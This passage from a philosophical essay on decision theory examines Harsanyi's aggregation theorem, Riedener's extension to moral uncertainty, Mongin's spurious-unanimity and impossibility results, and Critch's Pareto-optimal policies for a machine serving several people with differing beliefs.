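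Their worry about unreliable predictions is reasonable, but the robot can address it by treating the blockade's length as uncertain. Suppose the left room scores 1 and 4 on the two theories if the blockade continues, and −1 on both if it soon ends, because the patient will have died even though nobody was short of insulin. If the robot considers the two outcomes equally likely, the left room's expected scores are 0 and 1.5, against 0 and 3 for the right room. The robot should therefore save the patient, since the right room is now at least as good on both theories and better on one. The theories no longer both favour saving the insulin, because their agreement depended on treating a doubtful forecast as certain.

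## Does respecting dominance commit the agent to adding up its objectives?

An agent who adds up expected scores, with positive weights and the same credences for every option, always respects dominance. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows that if an agent respects dominance among all gambles, and her overall ranking of gambles meets the usual standards of decision theory, then she ranks them by a weighted sum. Dominance alone doesn't rank two options when one scores higher on R1 and the other on R2, so it seems to leave her free to add the scores, multiply them or look only at the lower one, but the theorem removes most of this freedom.

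To see why gambles matter, suppose she multiplies the scores. An option with 4 on both objectives gets 16, while an option with 9 on R1 and 1 on R2 gets only 9, as does one with 1 on R1 and 9 on R2. Multiplying doesn't conflict with dominance among these three options. But a fair coin toss between the two lopsided options has an expected score of 5 on each objective, so it dominates the option with 4 on both. She prefers the option with 4 on both to either result of the toss, so it seems she should also prefer it to the toss itself. She has to give up multiplication, dominance, or the idea that an option better than every possible result of a gamble is better than the gamble.

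### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi was writing about people rather than objectives. Each person ranks lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and so does an observer who judges what is best for society. The theorem requires all of these rankings to satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one ranks above the other or they tie.
- Transitivity: if a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a ranks at least as high as c.
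- Independence: if a ranks above b, then a chance of a ranks above the same chance of b, when the rest of the lottery is the same.
- Continuity: if a ranks above b and b above c, then some lottery between a and c ranks above b, and another ranks below it.

Anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

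The theorem also requires the observer to respect the Pareto principle, which Mongin and Pivato divide into two parts. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If nobody prefers the second lottery and at least one person prefers the first, the observer prefers the first. Given all this, take any utility functions U_1, …, U_n that represent the n people's rankings in this way, and any such function W for the observer. Then there are positive numbers a_1, …, a_n and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

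W(p) = a_1 U_1(p) + … + a_n U_n(p) + b.

The first part of the Pareto principle is enough to produce the sum, but some of the weights might then be zero or negative. The second part lets us choose positive ones.

For two people, the proof is short. Consider four outcomes:

| Outcome | First person's utility | Second person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gains | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first gains | 1 | 0 |
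| Only the second gains | 0 | 1 |
| Both gain | 1 | 1 |

A fair coin toss between the two outcomes in which only one person gains gives each person an expected utility of 1/2. So does a toss between "neither gains" and "both gain". Both people are indifferent between the two tosses, so the observer must be too. If we set W at 0 for "neither gains", then W for "both gain" must equal the sum of W for the two single gains. The second person's gain therefore adds the same amount to W whether or not the first person has gained. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use similar pairs of even-chance lotteries in their own proof, and note that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which led later writers to supply new proofs.

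The general argument has the same form. Any two lotteries that give the two people the same pair of expected utilities must have the same W, so W depends only on that pair. Mixing two lotteries averages their pairs and, because the observer satisfies the axioms too, their values of W. Plotted above the plane of possible pairs, W must therefore form a flat surface, with the equation W = a_1 U_1 + a_2 U_2 + b. Raising one person's utility while the other's stays the same must raise W, so both weights are positive.

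This last step assumes that the two utilities can vary separately. If the two people have identical preferences, many pairs of weights give the same ranking. Usually, the weights are unique once we have chosen the utility functions, but the theorem does not determine their size. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and it fails when they do not.

### Riedener's version for theories of value

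If we replace the people with objectives and the observer with the agent, Harsanyi's theorem applies directly. But each weight mixes the agent's credence in an objective with the scale of its scores. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) proves a version that separates the two, in which the objectives are theories about which outcomes are better than others. A prospect assigns a probability to each pair of a theory and an outcome, so it can represent the agent's uncertainty about both what will happen and which theory is true.

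Riedener requires each theory's ranking and the agent's overall ranking to satisfy the four axioms, and links the rankings with a Pareto condition. For prospects with the same credences in the theories, this condition requires the overall ranking to respect the weaker form of conditional ex ante dominance, and to treat two prospects as equally good if every theory with nonzero credence does.

The theorem's conclusion is that a single function u(i,x), which gives a number to each pair of a theory i and an outcome x, represents all the rankings at once. The agent ranks prospects by the expected value of u, and each theory ranks them by the expected value of its own part of u. To see why, apply the axioms to the overall ranking first, which yields some function u. Then compare prospects that differ only in what happens if theory i is true. The Pareto condition forces the agent to rank these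 as theory i does, so u must agree with theory i's own scores except for the choice of zero and unit. In other words, u(i,x) = w_i R_i(x) + t_i, with w_i positive. For prospects with the same credences, the constants t_i make no difference, and the agent ranks by

Σ_i w_i P(i) C_i(a).

This sum guarantees conditional dominance. Therefore, given the axioms, an agent respects dominance among all prospects if and only if it maximises a sum of this kind.

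The proof needs some strange-looking prospects. In one of Riedener's examples, a trustworthy demon builds a button that benefits an animal if all welfare matters and a human if only human welfare matters. The agent must also compare prospects with different credences in the theories, although nobody can choose which theory is true. Riedener replies that such prospects are conceivable, so a theory of what is better under uncertainty should cover them. An agent who distrusts these comparisons can use Harsanyi's theorem instead, which needs only ordinary lotteries and fixed credences. She is still committed to a weighted sum, but she cannot tell how much of each weight comes from her credence in a theory and how much from the theory's scale.

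### From one judgement to all the others

Suppose the agent has credence 0.8 in R1 and 0.2 in R2, and judges that gaining 1 point on R1 would be exactly as good as gaining 2 points on R2. Dominance does not require this judgement, but once she has made it, she must also be indifferent between gaining 3 points on R1 and gaining 6 on R2.

Under R1, a one-in-three chance of the 3 points is worth the same as 1 point for certain. R2 is unaffected, so by the Pareto condition the agent is indifferent between the two. In the same way, she is indifferent between a one-in-three chance of the 6 points on R2 and 2 points for certain. She is already indifferent between the two certain gains, so she must be indifferent between the two chances. If she preferred the 3 points to the 6, or the reverse, Independence would require her to prefer one chance to the other, so she must be indifferent between the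 3 points and the 6 as well.

The original judgement also fixes the ratio of the weights. It implies that 0.8 × w_1 × 1 = 0.2 × w_2 × 2, so w_2 is twice w_1. If we set w_1 at 1 and w_2 at 2, an option that gains 3 points on R1 and loses 5 on R2 changes the total by 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 × 5 = 0.4, so she should take it. If it lost 7 points on R2, the change would be −0.4 and she should refuse it. With more objectives, she needs one such judgement to link each new objective to the rest.

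She cannot then adjust the weights from case to case. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies Harsanyi's theorem to machines that learn from rewards, also concludes that the same weights hold in every state and for every policy. The firefighting robot violated this requirement by using different credences for different rooms.

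Her judgement alone does not separate credence from scale. Compare her with a second agent who has different credences and weights:

| | Credence in R1 and R2 | Weights on R1 and R2 | Credence times weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 2 | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| Second agent | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 |

Both give a point on R1 twice the weight of a point on R2, so they make the same choices as long as their credences don't change. They differ when they evaluate prospects in which R1 and R2 are stipulated to be equally likely to be correct. The first agent then equates 2 points on R1 with 1 point on R2, while the second equates 1 point on R1 with 2 on R2. This is why Riedener's theorem covers prospects with different credences. But the theorem takes the credences as given, and Riedener thinks that a claim such as "this theory has a probability of 0.05" itself needs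 explaining. A more complex theorem later in the book is meant to separate credences from values without assuming either.

The theorem also excludes many rival rules. My Favourite Theory violates the Pareto condition, because it is indifferent between two options that tie on the most credible theory even if one of them is better on every other theory. Breaking such ties by consulting the next most credible theory satisfies the Pareto condition but violates Continuity. The agent must then prefer any chance of gaining a point on the first theory, however small, to gaining a point on the second for certain, whereas Continuity requires a small enough chance to rank below the certain gain. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains a matching result for learning machines. No single reward function that scores each step by the current situation can express a strict order of priority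 among several reward functions, except in degenerate cases, such as when all of them are trivial, equivalent or exact opposites.

### Do the scores measure value?

Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the sum might not be a sum of welfare, and John Weymark's 1991 survey of the debate helped persuade many others of this. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents how someone ranks lotteries. As Mongin and Pivato explain, its cube represents the same ranking equally well, provided we cube each lottery's expected utility rather than average the cubed utilities of its outcomes. The original function is special only because it lets us calculate by averaging. If someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to $500 for certain, the function must rise more from $500 to $1,000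 than from $0 to $500. That may reflect a taste for risk, and the second $500 need not do the person more good than the first.

The same can happen with objectives. Riedener imagines a theory that ranks prospects by the expected square root of the value of their outcomes. Like the risk-averse standards in Dietrich's example, it ranks an even chance of 4 or 0 no higher than a certain 1. The theory satisfies all four axioms, so an agent who gives it some credence and respects dominance will add up square roots of value rather than amounts of value.

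Riedener defines amounts of value by how they count in gambles. On this definition, if two improvements always count equally when we evaluate prospects, they are equal improvements, and the example's description of the theory's values is wrong. Riedener presents this as a useful definition, not a discovery, and accepts that there are others. We could instead compare improvements by how they count when they occur at different times. But someone who claims to value money in proportion to its amount, and also to be averse to risk about that value, has to explain what the first claim means apart from choices between gambles.

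Mongin and Pivato argue that the axioms do not show that these utilities measure welfare, but that the critics have not shown that they fail to, and that additional axioms could establish the link. Even without them, the theorem implies that the trade-offs within any group of people do not depend on how well off everyone else is, and this holds however we measure welfare. For an agent with three objectives, how much of R1 she would give up for R2 cannot depend on her score on R3.

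The objection therefore affects what the agent can claim to be maximising more than what she should choose. The options are ranked in the same order whether we call the scores value or only a way of representing a ranking. The objection matters more if she has an independent measure of value and wants to know whether to add up that measure across objectives. The theorem gives her no reason to do so unless each objective already ranks gambles by the measure's average.

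### What the weights consist in

Riedener extends the definition to comparisons between theories. On this account, a gain on R1 is twice as large as a gain on R2 if and only if it counts for twice as much in the overall ranking, after adjusting for credence. The comparison is a fact about the overall ranking, so it does not require a separate scale for measuring both gains.

Sepielli had already objected that this kind of definition assumes what it should prove. If comparisons are defined as whatever makes the agent maximise expected value, it is no surprise that she should maximise expected value. Riedener replies that the axioms and the Pareto condition establish nearly all of the result. They already imply that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of the theories' scores, and they exclude both My Favourite Theory and aversion to risk across theories. The definition excludes only the one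 remaining alternative, that some theory constantly counts for more, or less, than its credence and the true size of its values would justify.

This reply seems right about the logic, but it shows that the definition offers little help to an undecided agent. If she does not know how to trade R1 against R2, learning that the correct comparison is the one implied by the correct trade does not help her. MacAskill raises a related objection, that one prospect is better than another because of how the theories' values compare, not the reverse. Riedener answers that the definition states an identity, so neither fact explains the other, and that something else can explain both.

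On Riedener's view, that something else is a set of norms for forming beliefs. Riedener calls this constructivism, because the correct comparisons are whatever results from following the norms, and there is no independent fact about them. Three candidate norms are to prefer simpler sets of beliefs, to change one's mind no more than new evidence requires, and to prefer beliefs that support one another. Suppose someone has always thought that only pleasure has value, and now suspects that beauty has value too. The simplest assumption is that pleasure is worth the same on both theories, rather than, say, 113.27 times as much on one of them. This assumption also avoids a needless change of mind about pleasure. And if she thinks she overlooked beauty because she was insensitive to it, that gives her no reason to think she misjudged pleasure.

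The norms are less decisive when the theories have less in common. Suppose that on her new theory, keeping promises and helping others are valuable, while lying and stealing are very bad. She could start by assuming that helping is equally valuable on both theories. But if lying is much worse than failing to help on the new theory, this assumption implies that she may have been enormously wrong about lying, so the norm against large changes of mind favours a smaller scale for the new theory. How she explains her possible mistake also matters. If she thinks she came to idolize kindness because she received little as a child, she may have overrated helping. If she thinks she mistook the badness of harm for a mere rule against harming, she may have underrated how bad harm is.

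Two people who are unsure between the same theories can therefore be right to use different weights. Riedener accepts this, and compares it to how rational people can start from different credences. Riedener also accepts that the norms will sometimes support only a rough comparison, for instance that breaking a promise is worse than some number of minor pains and less bad than some larger number. The overall ranking is then incomplete, so the basic theorem no longer applies.

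Related theorems do not assume Completeness. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes one by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in which each person and the observer can have a set of utility functions. Each of the observer's functions must still be a weighted sum of utility functions, one from each person. The observer still adds up utilities, but several sums may be acceptable, and they may rank the options differently.

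### Objectives that violate the axioms

Some theories of value themselves violate the axioms. A theory on which any gain in wellbeing outweighs every gain in beauty violates Continuity, as does one that gives no weight to outcomes below some threshold of probability. Some forms of risk aversion violate Independence. Riedener finds Completeness the least plausible axiom. A successful musician's life may be neither better nor worse than a successful lawyer's. The two lives may not be equally good either, since a slightly better version of the musician's life might still not be better than the lawyer's.

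An agent who respects dominance faces this problem even if she gives such a theory a low credence. Suppose she has credence 0.01 in the theory that puts wellbeing before beauty. When two prospects differ only in what happens if that theory is true, the Pareto condition requires her to rank them exactly as the theory does. Her overall ranking then violates Continuity too, and no single utility function can represent it.

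Riedener therefore limits the theorem to agents whose theories all satisfy the axioms, but argues that this covers a large and interesting range. Many apparent violations of Independence disappear if we describe outcomes more fully, for example by including in the outcome that a person had a fair chance. However, if it is reasonable to give some credence to theories that violate the axioms, then the axioms cannot be requirements on every rational agent's overall ranking. The same argument also cannot settle doubts about expected value itself, since almost every rival way of handling uncertainty about value violates either the axioms or the Pareto condition.

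### Can weaker conditions do the same work?

An agent could respond by rejecting the axioms and keeping only some minimal form of dominance. Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, shows that this leaves less room than one might expect. Bradley returns to the case of an observer and several people, whose wellbeing we can measure on a common scale, and does not assume that anyone can assign probabilities to the states. Rankings must still be complete, transitive and continuous. Three further conditions apply:

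- Swapping people's levels of wellbeing within a state leaves the outcome equally good.
- If one prospect has an outcome at least as good as another's in every state, it is at least as good overall.
- The observer follows unanimous individual rankings, but only when the two prospects' outcomes in each state are reshufflings of each other, or when everyone fares equally well in every state of both.

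The third condition is much weaker than Harsanyi's Pareto principle because it lets the observer override unanimity for the sake of equality. But together the three conditions imply a strong form of the sure-thing principle. If two prospects have the same outcome in some states, only the other states can affect which prospect is better.

Bradley illustrates the proof with two people, Jocelyn and Kit, and three states. Suppose both people prefer wellbeing of (1, 1, 1) across the states to (4, 0, 1), but prefer (4, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). Many people have preferences like these about money, because (1, 1, 1) offers certainty. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, since the two choices differ only in the third state, where both options give 1 in the first choice and 0 in the second.

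| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect I: Jocelyn, Kit | 1, 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Prospect II: Jocelyn, Kit | 4, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Jocelyn and Kit both prefer their share of prospect I, and the prospects' outcomes in each state are reshufflings of each other, so the third condition requires the observer to prefer prospect I too. But because the outcomes are reshufflings, the first two conditions make the prospects equally good. All three conditions can hold only if Jocelyn and Kit do not have such preferences.

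Similar arguments show that everyone must rank individual prospects in the same way, and that neither they nor the observer can prefer bets with known probabilities to otherwise similar bets with unknown ones. Anyone who wants to allow these attitudes must give up one of the conditions. The second condition is the most open to challenge, because of the economist Peter Diamond's objection about fairness.

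Several egalitarian rules satisfy all of Bradley's conditions, so the conditions do not imply that the observer adds up wellbeing. They also do not imply that a prospect's value is the average value of its outcomes, although they remove the usual reasons for denying this. Reaching Harsanyi's sum requires the full Pareto principle, which applies even when the two prospects differ in how equally people fare.

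The first condition is also harder to accept for objectives than for people. Swapping the scores on R1 and R2 leaves an outcome equally good only if the scores are on a common scale and the agent has the same credence in both objectives. If the scale is common but her credences are 0.9 in R1 and 0.1 in R2, 10 points on R1 and none on R2 is far better than the reverse. Harsanyi and Riedener place stronger conditions on her overall ranking, but they do not require her to start with a common scale.

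## Does agreement count when it rests on different beliefs?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. When beliefs differ, people can all prefer the same option for reasons that contradict each other. Suppose Pierre and Georges are considering a duel. Each man scores 1 for winning, −2 for losing and 0 for not fighting. Each gives himself a 0.9 chance of winning, so each has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 from fighting. Both prefer to fight, so by the ex ante Pareto principle the duel is better than no duel.

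A man whose chance of winning is p has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. Exactly one of them will win, so their chances add up to 1 and cannot both exceed 2/3. Therefore, no single belief about the duel supports both preferences. On any single belief, the two expected scores add up to −1, because one man will gain 1 and the other will lose 2.

The example comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), where losing scores −5 and each man is at least 85% sure of winning. They argue that the men's agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that society should forbid it. The men agree because their disagreement about who will win cancels out their disagreement about who should win.

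### Spurious unanimity

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) introduced the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. The paper dates from 1997 and shaped the debate long before a journal published it.

Mongin argues that an observer judging what is best for society needs reasons for ranking one option above another. A bare preference is not such a reason, since it may express only a taste or overlook important consequences. Under the Pareto principle, the observer may draw only on people's preferences and their reasons for them. The observer can adopt those reasons if they agree, but if they conflict, choosing between them requires a further rule, which the Pareto principle does not supply. In that case, the fact that everyone prefers an option gives the observer no reason to favour or oppose it.

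In one of Mongin's examples, an international organisation would pay for a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's inhabitants expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that their way of life will disappear, and they welcome this because they consider it backward. The others value their way of life and expect it to survive, because they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses. They want the bridge because it would make life a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation should not use this agreement to justify building it.

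Two people can prefer the same prospect even when they disagree about both probabilities and outcomes. Suppose one person thinks an event is more likely than not, the other thinks it is less likely than not, and they rank two outcomes in opposite orders. One prospect yields the first person's favourite outcome if the event happens and the second person's favourite if it does not. Both people will prefer it to the prospect with the outcomes swapped. Mongin shows that, under standard assumptions, any difference in two people's probabilities guarantees that such an event exists.

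Mongin also applies the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the first effect and dislike the second, sentimentalists the reverse, and both groups favour the bridge on balance. Mongin thinks this agreement has no authority either. That is harder to accept, because nobody is mistaken about the facts and everyone will get a result they prefer. The same view about objectives would also undermine most dominance arguments, since moral theories that recommend the same act often do so for different reasons. For an agent who is unsure which theory is correct, it is enough that the act is better whichever theory is correct, even if the theories' reasons differ.

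### Mongin's impossibility theorem

In 1995, Mongin proved a theorem showing that differing beliefs create a problem for Harsanyi's approach. The theorem uses Leonard Savage's axioms. If a person's ranking of prospects satisfies these axioms, we can derive from it both a utility function and the probability that the person assigns to each state. Suppose that two people, A and B, and an observer all satisfy the axioms, that the observer respects the ex ante Pareto principle, and that A and B agree about at least one pair of certain outcomes. Then if A and B have different utility functions, they must assign the same probabilities to the states.

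Mongin and Pivato sketch the argument for two states. Let q_A and q_B be the two people's probabilities and V_A and V_B their utilities, and let q and Z be the observer's. Consider a prospect that yields outcome x_1 in state s1 and x_2 in state s2. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto principle makes the observer's value a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. Leaving out a constant,

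q(s1) Z(x_1) + q(s2) Z(x_2) = a_A q_A(s1) V_A(x_1) + a_A q_A(s2) V_A(x_2) + a_B q_B(s1) V_B(x_1) + a_B q_B(s2) V_B(x_2).

The four terms on the right must reduce to the two on the left for every prospect. Setting one person's weight to zero would achieve this, but the observer would then ignore that person. If A and B have the same probabilities, we can factor the probabilities out, which leaves Harsanyi's sum of utilities. If they have the same utilities, we can factor those out instead, and the observer's probabilities become an average of A's and B's. Neither method works if A and B differ in both probabilities and utilities.

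Looking at one state at a time shows why. In s1, the observer weighs A's utility against B's in the ratio a_A q_A(s1) to a_B q_B(s1). In s2, the ratio is a_A q_A(s2) to a_B q_B(s2). Savage's axioms require the observer to rank outcomes in the same way whatever the state, so the two ratios must be equal. Since each person's probabilities add up to 1, this happens only if q_A and q_B are the same. (The condition that A and B agree about one pair of outcomes excludes exact opponents, for whom the ratio could change without affecting the ranking.)

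Let s1 be the state in which Pierre would win the duel and s2 the state in which Georges would. An observer who adds up the men's expected scores with equal weight gives the winner's score nine times the weight of the loser's in both states, and therefore favours the duel.

Weakening Savage's axioms does not help much. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains even if we replace the sure-thing principle with the much milder rule that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is better in every state. Letting the observer rank outcomes differently in different states avoids the impossibility, but the observer's ranking then no longer determines a unique set of probabilities. Mongin and Pivato consider this too serious a drawback.

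### Ex ante, ex post or a restricted principle

Many welfare economists give up the ex ante principle and keep only the ex post one. The observer then respects unanimity about outcomes and uses her own probabilities to judge prospects. If she gives Pierre and Georges equal weight, she rejects the duel whatever she believes about their skill. Mongin complains that this approach leaves open where the observer's probabilities should come from.

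A deeper objection, which Mongin and Pivato credit to Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, is that no outcome is final. Winning a duel may lead to glory, prison or revenge, so treating "Pierre wins" as an outcome ignores a further gamble. When the ex post observer describes the outcomes more finely, her preference between two options can flip, then flip back when she refines the description again. On this view, all preferences are really ex ante, and the ex post principle is an arbitrary restriction of the ex ante one.

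Other writers restrict the ex ante principle to exclude cases like the duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only to prospects for which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that an observer satisfies the unanimous-indifference version of this restricted principle exactly when her utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and her probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, she would give Pierre a 0.5 chance of winning, and each man's expected score would be −0.5.

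This restriction excludes a lot of harmless agreement, since people rarely assign exactly the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a looser test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Everyone must prefer the option, and there must be a single belief, even if nobody holds it, under which they would all prefer it. They reason that tastes cannot be wrong, but a trade that depends on incompatible beliefs shows that someone may be mistaken. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, which requires that everyone would still prefer the option under each person's beliefs in turn.

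Two further cases show how the tests differ. Two partners in a joint venture each gain 1 if it succeeds and lose 1 if it fails. One puts the chance of success at 0.9 and the other at 0.7. In the second case, a cautious farmer wants drought insurance if the chance of drought is above 0.2, and thinks it is 0.4. The insurer will sell if the chance is below 0.3, and thinks it is 0.1.

| When unanimity counts | Duel | Joint venture | Insurance |
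|---|---|---|---|
| Always (the full ex ante principle) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only if everyone agrees on the probabilities | No | No | No |
| Only if some single belief supports everyone's preference | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only if each person's belief supports everyone's preference | No | Yes | No |

The insurance deal exists partly because the farmer is more averse to risk, and both sides would accept it if they both believed the chance of drought was 0.25. The no-betting test therefore allows this useful trade, which the other two restrictions leave out.

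Similar problems arise when people lack precise probabilities. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for such people. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who each have a set of probabilities. They call one policy at least as good as another only if every probability in their set supports this. Ann and Bob may both refuse to call the status quo at least as good as a reform, Ann because her set includes a probability of 0.8 for one state, and Bob because his includes a probability of 0.2 for the same state. The paper therefore also examines a principle that respects such agreement only when people's tastes do not conflict.

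### Complementary ignorance

Even people with the same tastes can agree on the wrong option if each lacks information that another has. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call this complementary ignorance. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same utilities and initially assign the same probabilities to three events, E1, E2 and E3. Alice then privately learns that E3 is false, and Bob privately learns that E1 is false.

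| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of option f for both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility of option g for both | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Initial probability for both | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Alice's new probability | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob's new probability | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Both now expect 0.96 from f and 0.04 from g, and they agree on the probability of each result. But their combined information shows that E2 is true and that g is better. All three restricted principles wrongly favour f. Averaging the probabilities also fails, since any average gives E2 a probability of 0.04. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's principle could already pool their private information, because each person's probabilities show which states that person has ruled out.

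Mongin and Pivato's preferred solution divides uncertainty into two kinds. People may disagree about subjective matters, such as how a new bridge will affect a country, but they share probabilities for objective ones, such as a fair lottery. The Pareto principle applies only when all the remaining uncertainty is objective. Society then adds up people's utilities but forms its own beliefs about subjective matters. If we extend the principle to subjective matters, everyone's probabilities must again be identical.

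This deals with both the duel and complementary ignorance but leaves society's beliefs almost unconstrained. Society could assign a high probability to an event that every member thinks unlikely without violating any of the conditions. Mongin and Pivato see this freedom as an advantage, because a good observer should work out what people know instead of averaging their opinions, but their theorem includes no method for doing so.

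### The case for respecting the agreement anyway

People can disagree even when neither has private information. Suppose Pierre and Georges have told each other everything they know and each is still confident of winning. Someone who stops the duel then has to claim that at least one of them is wrong, and stopping it leaves both worse off by their own estimates.

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, develops this defence with a less violent example. Two partners would share the profits of an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent conditions are both met, and nothing otherwise. The investment is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 0.1. One partner gives the conditions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other 0.1 and 0.9. Both therefore put the chance of success at 0.09 and want to refuse. But if we first average their probabilities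 for each condition, we get 0.5 for both and a 0.25 chance of success, so "the group" should invest.

Nehring assumes that the partners know each other's opinions and how the group's figure was reached, and still disagree with that figure, so making them invest would be paternalistic. Nehring gives two reasons for siding with the partners. A pluralist holds that rational people can disagree even when they have shared all their information, so their disagreement doesn't show that anyone has reasoned badly. A liberal may accept that someone has made a mistake, but holds that people have a right to make one in their own affairs.

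Both reasons depend on the partners having their own interests at stake. Nehring argues that if they were trustees investing a child's inheritance, their preferences would carry no weight in themselves, and their opinions would only be evidence about what was best for the child. The ex ante Pareto principle would then lose its main support. The liberal argument has some force for duellists who risk only their own lives, but much less for two generals who agree to a battle because each expects to win, since most of those who die will be other people.

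### One agent with several objectives

An agent who is unsure which objective is correct is more like a trustee. She wrongs nobody by overruling a moral theory or a reward function, because these are not people with a right to make their own mistakes. The liberal defence therefore cannot justify her relying on conditional ex ante dominance. She does not need it, because the credences behind that kind of agreement are all her own.

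Ruth's evening with her aunt shows the difference. When her cousin is right nine times in ten, the booking beats cooking on both objectives. Yet Ruth's credence that the booking is for the quiet tea room is 0.9 if rest is what matters and only 0.1 if food is. These conditional credences differ as sharply as the duellists' beliefs.

Now suppose that two aunts are coming instead. One cares only about rest and the other only about food, and each is 90% sure that the cousin has booked her kind of place. Each aunt expects 7.2 from the booking and 5 from a meal at home, so both prefer the booking. But the booking will score 8 for one aunt and 0 for the other, a total of 8, while cooking would give them a total of 10. Their agreement is spurious, because each aunt needs more than a 5/8 chance of getting her kind of place to prefer the booking, and no single belief gives both of them that chance.

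With one aunt, only the score on the correct objective counts. Ruth has a credence of 0.9 that the booking will score 8 on that objective, so she should accept. Her conditional credences do not contradict each other, because each is based on a different supposition.

We can also see this by rearranging her overall value. Suppose the scores are already on a common scale, with any weights included. Since P(i)P(s | i) and P(s)P(i | s) both equal P(i,s),

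V(a) = Σ_i P(i) Σ_s P(s | i) R_i(a,s) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_i P(i | s) R_i(a,s).

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected value, taken over a single set of credences about the state. The inner sum is the utility of option a in state s. This utility is state-dependent because the weight on each objective is its credence given that state. In the tea-room state, Ruth gives rest a weight of 0.9 and food a weight of 0.1, since the cousin's choice is evidence that rest is what matters. The booking's utility there is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. In the restaurant state the weights are reversed, and the booking's utility is again 7.2.

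This is how a single agent avoids Mongin's theorem. The theorem requires the observer to rank outcomes the same way in every state, so four terms have to reduce to two. Ruth has no reason to accept that requirement when the state is evidence about the objective. She also doesn't face the problem that troubled Mongin and Pivato, because she starts with her credences and does not have to infer them from her preferences. If state and objective are independent, P(i | s) equals P(i), so the utility no longer depends on the state and the weights are fixed, as in Harsanyi.

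Averaging also becomes legitimate. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in each of two objectives, and her credences conditional on each objective match Alice's and Bob's new probabilities respectively. Her overall credences must then be the averages, 0.48, 0.04 and 0.48. She should not conclude that E2 is true, because Alice and Bob each learned something, while she has only made two suppositions, at most one of which is correct.

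All this assumes that the agent believes in the connection between state and objective. Coherence doesn't guarantee that she does, because any credences P(i) and P(s | i) define a joint credence. Suppose a minister consults an optimistic utilitarian and a pessimistic egalitarian, each with their own economic forecast. If she uses each adviser's forecast with that adviser's values, she acts as if good economic news were evidence for utilitarianism. Unless she believes that, any agreement between the advisers may be as spurious as the duellists'. She should form her own forecast and use it to evaluate the options by each adviser's values.

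### An AI system that serves several people

The same formula appears in work on machines that act for several people with different beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks which policies are Pareto-optimal for such a machine when we judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another.

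In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

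No robot that adds up their utilities with fixed weights can match this. With roughly equal weights, it always splits the cake. With a weight above 2/3 on one person, it always gives that person everything. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead choose at each step the action that maximises

w_1 P_1(o) E_1 + w_2 P_2(o) E_2.

Here w_1 and w_2 are the starting weights, P_j(o) is the probability, under person j's initial beliefs, of the machine's observations so far given its actions, and E_j is person j's expected utility under their own beliefs. Priority therefore shifts towards whoever predicted the observations better. If the weights start at 1/2 each and the robot sees red, Alice's becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it is worth 10. If Alice and Bob had the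 same beliefs, the ratio of the weights would never change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

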